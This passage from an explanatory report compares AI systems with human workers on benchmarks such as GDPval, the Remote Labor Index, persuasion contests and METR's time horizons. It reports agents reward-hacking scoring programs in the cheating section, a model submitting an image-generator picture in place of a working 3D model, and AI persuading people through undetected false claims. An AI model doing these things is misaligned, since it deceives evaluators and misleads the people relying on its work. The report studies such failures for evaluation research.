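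These percentages include ties, so the score that indicates parity is somewhat above 50%. If graders rated a fifth of comparisons as ties, for example, two equally good professionals would each get 60% (half of the remaining 80%, plus the 20% of ties). Epoch AI's page about GDPval shows the percentage of outright wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an option.

#### How bad the failures are

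A preference between two pieces of work does not show whether the worse one was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version.

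A win rate doesn't reflect how serious a failure is. Recommending fraud counts the same as formatting a table badly, yet a professional who occasionally recommended fraud would soon lose their job, even if their work was usually a little better than a colleague's.

The tasks also come with more guidance than many professionals get. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. A good employee would often know these things already or ask.

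#### From win rates to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the AI first and doing the task personally if the result wasn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the AI's working time, R is the time the professional needs to review its work, w is the AI's win rate and H is the time the professional would need without AI.

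The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing the AI's work took 109. GPT-5 finished in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast, but its win rate was only 39%. If a professional reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

If instead 85% of an AI system's work were good enough to keep, roughly GPT-5.5's score for wins and ties, and the times stayed the same, work would go 2.3 times as fast. Even a system that never failed would make work only about 3.6 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each piece. In practice, reviewers might get faster with experience, and they could repair a poor draft instead of starting again. But the formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

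### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost about $630 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that AI developers cannot train on them.

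Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

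In the first round, no agent scored above 2.5%. Across roughly 400 evaluations, graders found that about 46% of the AI's work was poor quality, 36% had missing parts, and about 18% included corrupt or empty files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

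Scores have since risen considerably. In the Center for AI Safety's update, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 projects, so its true rate is probably between about 12% and 21%.

Better models are only part of the reason, because the harness also improved. Agents now get more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI system criticises each draft until it accepts the draft or the budget runs out. Fable 5 also had three times the budget of the other two models, because it costs more per unit of text. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were therefore not compared at equal cost, but Fable 5's lead is large enough that the model itself probably accounts for much of it.

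#### Why humans still do the grading

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human graders with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on older models so that the judge's overall acceptance rate matched the human rate, then applied it to newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the human rate, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human rate. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

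One architecture project helps explain the inflated scores. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. To notice this, a grader has to open the file in design software and inspect it, which AI systems are still bad at. On this kind of work, an AI judge is useful for comparing AI models, but not for deciding whether one has reached a professional standard.

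### Why the two benchmarks give different pictures

GPT-5.5 has a score on both benchmarks, and its score on GDPval is more than 13 times as high.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations | Freelance projects, many in design, video and audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours (published tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| What graders see | Unlabelled work | AI work beside a labelled human reference |
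| Average time per judgement | More than an hour | About 11 minutes |
| Criterion for success | Preferred to the professional's work, or tied | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The difference in criteria probably explains less than it seems. Both benchmarks count a tie with the human as a success. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work, but most of the freelancers' work had met that standard, so work of equal quality should usually meet it too.

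The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists mostly of office tasks in which the model reads files and produces text, tables or slides. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to build something in specialised software, look at or listen to the result, and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed because they could not check their work this way, especially in architecture, game development and web development.

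Project length is a less convincing explanation. Models won less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but their success rates on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Current models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which takes a skilled person little time, yet they can finish in minutes some illustration and coding projects that would take a person hours.

The grading conditions could bias the results in either direction. Graders who know which work is the AI's may be stricter with it. But the evaluators of freelance work had at most 20 minutes per project, so they may have missed faults that a client would find later. Neither team measured these effects.

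The human workers' pay is a poor guide to which benchmark is harder. GDPval's published tasks are worth about $54 an hour at median US wages, while the freelancers charged about $22 an hour, yet AI does much better against the higher-paid group. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since one comes from wage statistics and the other from the fees freelancers reported.

Neither benchmark covers a whole job. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on conversations with other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require teamwork or contact with the client. Even a score of 100% on both would not show whether an AI system could deal with a client who changes their mind halfway through a project.

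### Persuasion contests with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion, which can be measured without a panel of graders by checking whether people change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a person, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in opinion with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

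They used several human groups, which makes the effect of the reference group easy to see.

| Human group | Number of persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
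| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals for the contest and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. Even so, AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, a larger gap than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over ordinary crowd workers.

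The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, did no better than the tournament winners. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but the result suggests that a professional background predicts performance on this task no better than a good selection test does. Typing to strangers about public policy may also make poor use of skills that canvassers developed by talking to people.

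Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, four points below AI. The method moves extreme results towards the group average to allow for luck, but a check without this adjustment found no more persuaders who appeared to beat AI than would be expected by chance.

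#### Coaching people and slowing down AI

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

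Making the AI answer more slowly and briefly had a much larger effect. Normally it answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

As on RE-Bench, the result depends on the conditions. Message for message, AI argues about as skilfully as the coached debaters. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for predicting what happens when a campaign uses AI instead of debaters, since a campaign has no reason to slow its AI down.

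The researchers attribute the lead mainly to the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This does not prove that more information caused the lead, because there were few groups and the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from message length.

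The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders had made false claims. The experiment measured success by change of opinion, which a persuader can achieve with false information. An editor, a court or a debating judge would apply a different standard, under which AI might lose its lead over the debaters.

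#### Donations, and the effect after several months

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of nearly 15 pence is more certain.

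The participants were paid volunteers who didn't know the persuader, and all the conversations were in writing. A trusted friend, an experienced salesperson or a politician in the same room might do better against AI than the people in these experiments.

Most of the effect also wore off. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, in most cases ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

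## Tasks graded by the time or experience they require

Researchers can also place AI on a human scale by ranking tasks by how much they demand of people, then seeing how far up the ranking an AI system gets. The ranking stays the same from one model to the next, so researchers can compare models that no single exam would suit. METR ranks tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, grades cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need. Epoch AI sorts the mathematics problems in its FrontierMath benchmark into tiers of difficulty.

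### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, including these five:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
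| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times as fast by writing custom code for graphics processors | 8 hours |

Professionals averaging about five years of relevant experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and automatic scoring marked each attempt as a success or failure.

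Success rates fall as human time rises, so Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. With natural logarithms, the formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

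p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding, so h is the 50% time horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% time horizon is h / 4^(1/β). Success falls more steeply with task length when β is larger.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

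#### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the fit for an agent gives h = 4 hours and β = 1. The odds are then four hours divided by the length of the task.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1/4 | 20% |
| 24 hours | 1/6 | 14% |

The agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If β were 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

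The percentages are averages over many tasks, and a model's chance of success on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Results from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

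The values below come from METR's measurements. Some are rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the Claude Opus 4.5 value is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
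| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes, later about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons. The difference was larger for Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, no better than that of some older models. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours.

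On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

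Others have estimated time horizons for newer models from their scores on other measures. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which estimates the time horizon of the best publicly available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd based the estimate on Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities, so it assumes that the earlier relationship between that index and the time horizon still holds.

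### Why the highest values are uncertain

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with version 1.1 of its task suite. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, but the best models have begun to solve the hardest tasks in the suite. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

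METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper end is more than eight working days. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody can tell how much better, or whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. The trend over several years is more reliable than any one value, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all models.

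Human completion times are another source of error. In the original study, 21 tasks had no human timing, so METR's researchers estimated how long they would take a person. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that guesses are more common for the long tasks, which matter most for the latest models.

Even a measured time can be misleading. For the two groups of longer tasks in the original study, only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. If half of the people who try a task give up and the rest finish in three hours, it counts as a three-hour task. An agent with a 50% success rate on that task has done about as well as the people who tried it.

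#### Cheating

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for these "reward hacks" and changes the scores where necessary. The way evaluators treat these attempts can greatly affect the results.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. The last column below assumes β = 1, as in the earlier example.

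| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as success | 60% | 6 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 50% | 4 hours |
| Count it as failure | 40% | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants the work done. But it may underestimate what the agent can do, because an agent that found a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids this problem, but if agents mostly cheat on tasks they can't solve, the remaining tasks will be easier than average.

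### Well-defined tasks and messier work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI could replace knowledge workers. He bases part of his argument on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For instance, none of the tasks requires working with others, and few penalize a single mistake.

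Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is evidence against Witkin's strongest conclusion. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and METR has since found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

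In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Meeting that bar evidently doesn't require producing an evaluation that METR would find useful.

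A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. It found similar growth but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of ten hours for one kind of work and a few minutes for another.

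### What "a few days" of research would require

OpenAI's definition of a research intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". If that means three eight-hour days, a system would need a 50% horizon of 24 hours to complete such tasks half the time, and an 80% horizon of 24 hours to complete them 80% of the time. Given the ratio Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons, an 80% horizon of 24 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 100 to 145 hours, or 12 to 18 working days. Version 1.1 of METR's task suite cannot reliably measure even a 24-hour horizon.

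The time a task requires also depends on who does it. METR's testers were unfamiliar with the projects they worked on, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. In a small experiment with real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

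A "skilled researcher" at OpenAI presumably knows the company's code and earlier experiments. If the same ratio applied there, three days of that researcher's work would correspond to 120 to 432 hours on METR's scale, or about three weeks to two and a half months of full-time work. The ratio comes from a handful of tasks in one codebase and could be quite different for research. But it is large enough that a 24-hour horizon on METR's scale would be weak evidence that a system can do three days of an experienced researcher's work.

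OpenAI's data don't need this conversion because they cover its researchers' actual tasks. A logistic curve through the October rates of unaided success (46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for four to eight), placed at the ranges' geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, has a β of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. Extended to 24 hours, the curve predicts a success rate of about 17%, compared with 4% in the earlier calculation for a three-day project. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but neither is evidence that agents can reliably do three days of research alone.

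The curve's 80% horizon matches the 16 minutes that Naam estimated for OpenAI. He calculates that general capability scores would predict an 80% horizon of about nine hours on METR's tasks, 33 times as long. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the code could explain a factor of 5 to 18 of that gap, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 7 for other causes, such as messier tasks and differences in what counts as success.

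### Why time is not expertise

Skilled professionals set METR's human times for both short and long tasks. If a model's horizon rises from one hour to ten, it can do tasks that take such a professional ten hours instead of one. This differs from moving from intern to expert, because an intern and a leading expert can both work on a problem for ten hours, and the expert may solve it while the intern makes no progress.

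Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. One of his examples is a METR task that took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. They had to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, following a 3,000-word specification with many special cases. A patient programmer without specialist training could probably work through those rules. The trading program in the table of METR tasks above takes only eight hours, but it requires specialist skill in writing fast code for graphics processors.

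Some expert tasks are very short. A radiologist might take two minutes to recognise a rare tumour that a first-year medical student couldn't find in a week. METR bases a task's length on the times of people who succeed at it, so it would count a similar task as two minutes long, shorter than converting a simple data file.

METR excludes the most routine kind of long job. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a manager could divide them among 1,000 people. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault, so the worker has to remember what they have already tried. This kind of persistence is an ability that earlier models lacked, but it is different from specialist knowledge.

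Marcus's objection is stronger for individual tasks than for the suite as a whole. In the original study, the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates, so longer tasks are usually harder for AI, at least in software.

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated the shape of this relationship by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly elsewhere.

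Human time is a ratio scale, but AI ability does not rise by the same amount each time the horizon doubles. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Grading tasks by experience

The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity grades are closer to job tiers. The institute sorts tasks into levels, including apprentice, practitioner and expert, by the years of experience a person would typically need to do them. A short task would get a high grade if only a veteran could do it.

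In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said that AI models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Models released since 2025 are considerably stronger.

A person who can do expert-level work would normally find apprentice-level tasks easy. But in the year AI models first succeeded at expert-level tasks, they still failed about half of the apprentice-level tasks on average, though the averages may include weaker models. A first success at expert level therefore shows much less than reliable performance at that level would, and evaluators need to report success rates for the lower grades as well.

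Years of experience are also an imperfect measure of skill, since someone who has spent ten years defending office networks may know little about industrial equipment. A grade based on experience also doesn't show how long a task takes. An expert might finish one expert-level task in a few hours and need a month for another, and an AI system that can do the first may lose track of the second after a day. Evaluators who recorded both the experience and the time each task requires could tell whether the system lacks specialist knowledge or the ability to sustain a long project.

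## Why human expertise is hard to attribute to AI

The UK AI Security Institute grades a task as "expert-level" based on who can usually do it. An AI system that completes the task has matched experts on that task, but it may lack other things that make them experts. Researchers who study human expertise disagree about what those things are.

### What expertise means in people

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described expertise as the last of five stages in learning a skill. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the stages with drivers.

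| Stage | How the person acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features that anyone can recognise | Changes to second gear when the speedometer shows 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Also notices things that only experience teaches | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which determines what to pay attention to | Works out that the car is too fast for the bend, then decides what to do |
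| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, but has to work out the response | Feels that the car is too fast, then decides how hard to brake |
| Expert | Sees at once what matters and what to do | Lifts a foot off the accelerator and brakes without comparing options |

In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which Dreyfus takes as evidence that experts recognise good moves instead of calculating them.

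Dreyfus's five stages don't fit machines well. He compares the novice to a computer following a program, so a chess program that calculates by rules would be a novice even if it beat every grandmaster. Language models learn from examples, which is closer to how the expert learns. But from the competent stage onwards, people also feel responsible for their choices, and Dreyfus considers this involvement necessary for further progress. No ordinary performance test could show that an AI system cares about the outcome. A language model might combine the expert's quick recognition with the novice's detachment, which matches none of the stages.

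"Expert" is also not a rare rank in this model, since people can become experts at everyday skills such as driving (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021, *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*). Rousse and Dreyfus add a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated performers. They also observe that people can fall back to an earlier stage in an unfamiliar situation, so some unevenness is normal in humans.

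The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson defined an expert as someone who repeatedly performs better than others on tasks that represent the field. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* gives the example of chess masters, who almost always beat recreational players in tournaments. In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, Ericsson (2006) writes that long experience is necessary for very high performance but doesn't always lead to it.

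Psychologists still argue about how people reach that level. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* disputes Ericsson's claim that one special kind of practice matters most. It finds that this practice correlated with expertise at 0.56, compared with 0.51 for other purposeful practice. The argument does not affect his definition, which applies to machines fairly easily because it ignores how the performer acquired the skill. An AI system would need to get superior results consistently on the field's real work, so one brilliant answer or a high score on questions that leave out most of the job would not be enough.

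The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with interactional expertise can discuss a field competently with its specialists, as a science journalist might after years among physicists. People with contributory expertise can do the work and advance the field. To have contributory expertise, an AI system would have to produce work that specialists could use. Language models learn mainly from text, so they may well acquire interactional expertise much sooner.

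### Why the same exam score supports a weaker inference

A professional exam covers only a small part of what a profession requires, but it is a useful measure of a person's competence because people's knowledge, judgement and reliability tend to develop together. Someone who can explain contract law has usually spent years reading cases and learned to check that a case exists before citing it.

An AI system can have some of these qualities without the others. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. They see a wider risk that results such as a bar exam score lead people to trust AI too much.

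This can weaken an exam. Suppose 100 people and 100 AI systems take it, and half of each group have sound professional judgement.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 50 with sound judgement | 45 | 45 |
| Passes among the 50 without it | 5 | 40 |
| Share of all who pass that have sound judgement | 90% | 53% |

Passing a test is strong evidence that a person has sound judgement, because few people without it know enough to pass. For an AI system, passing raises the probability of sound judgement only from 50% to 53%.

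Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues formalize the argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A person can misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone set as the smallest set of questions that rules out every human misunderstanding.

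Mancoridis and colleagues argue that questions written to test people are valid tests of AI only if AI systems misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This is slightly too strong, because the questions would also work if AI had different misunderstandings, provided that each led to at least one wrong answer. But the questions may not detect misunderstandings that people never have, so an AI system can answer them correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

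To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to complete a poem in one.

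Requiring correct answers to several classification questions as well as a definition improved the prediction only modestly. The study's main weakness is that it has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples, but no measurements, to support their claim that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

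For the same reason, a failure at one task is weaker evidence about an AI system's other abilities than about a person's. A person who can't copy text from one program to another probably can't write software either, but an AI system might fail at the first and do well at the second.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for the condition that an exam must meet before its scores mean the same thing in two groups: measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with equal ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

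F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the test result, ξ is the underlying ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of results. Once the ability is known, the group should make no further difference.

If American students correctly answer a mathematics question about baseball scores more often than equally able Norwegian students, the question partly measures knowledge of baseball. A question with this fault is said to show differential item functioning (DIF). *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) explains that testing for it takes at least hundreds of examinees from each group.

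It's unclear what would count as a group of several hundred AI systems. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many of them derived from a very small number of originals. Researchers also disagree about whether a model is more like one person or a population, because different instructions can make it answer very differently.

#### Tests on language models

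The most direct test concerns personality, not professional knowledge. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr and colleagues compared how strongly each answer reflects the underlying trait in people and in models. A simple version of the relationship is

X = α + λξ + ε

where α is a constant, ε is random error and λ, the factor loading, is the strength of the link between trait and answer. If a test is invariant, λ should be the same in both groups. The models' loadings were substantially different, so the test either measured something else in them or measured nothing coherent.

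The models' average scores could still look human. Personality questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, the second answer is reverse-scored as 2, so the average is 3. That is close to a typical person's average, even though the model's answers contradict each other.

The evidence is mixed on whether the exam questions that are hard for school and university students are also hard for AI. Most of it comes from researchers who checked this because they hoped to try out new questions on AI instead of students.

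- *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) found a correlation of 0.87 between question statistics from GPT-3.5 and from people in college algebra. For GPT-4, the stronger model, it was only 0.78. The models' abilities also varied much less than the students' did.
- *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models in three school subjects and found none reliable enough to stand in for students.
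- *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) gave three models 184 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Like Brazilian students, the models did worse in mathematics and natural sciences than in other subjects, but the study considers it unrealistic to suppose that the causes were the same.

According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. Ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of another Brazilian exam, which had 1,031 questions.

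Two groups can find the same questions hard even though a score of 80% predicts good professional work in only one of them, so even agreement about which questions are hard would not establish invariance.

The statistics of many exams also assume that skill and difficulty lie on a single line. In the simplest form of item response theory, the probability of a correct answer is σ(s − d), where s is the test taker's skill, d is the question's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A test taker with a skill of 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. Under this model, everyone is less likely to answer a harder question correctly than an easier one, so it poorly describes a system that combines expert answers with beginner's mistakes. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) notes that research on language systems usually assumes a single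 line, and uses a version of the model with several dimensions to compare people with AI.

Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI and to develop new tests. They accept that benchmarks are still useful for ranking models. Their objection is also weaker when the test is a sample of the work itself. An employer who wants contracts reviewed can have an AI system review a hundred contracts and count the errors, without assuming that it has a lawyer's understanding. The employer needs that assumption only to predict how the system will handle work unlike the sample.

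### What joins the tasks of a job

A profession consists of many tasks, and the worker supplies much of what connects them. A lawyer who drafts a contract knows what the client is worried about, remembers last month's negotiation, learns from the other side's objections and is accountable for the result. A test that presents each task separately provides the context in advance and leaves out the learning and accountability.

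An Epoch AI researcher encountered this problem while trying to automate their own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, trying to get an agent to succeed.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Forecast chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
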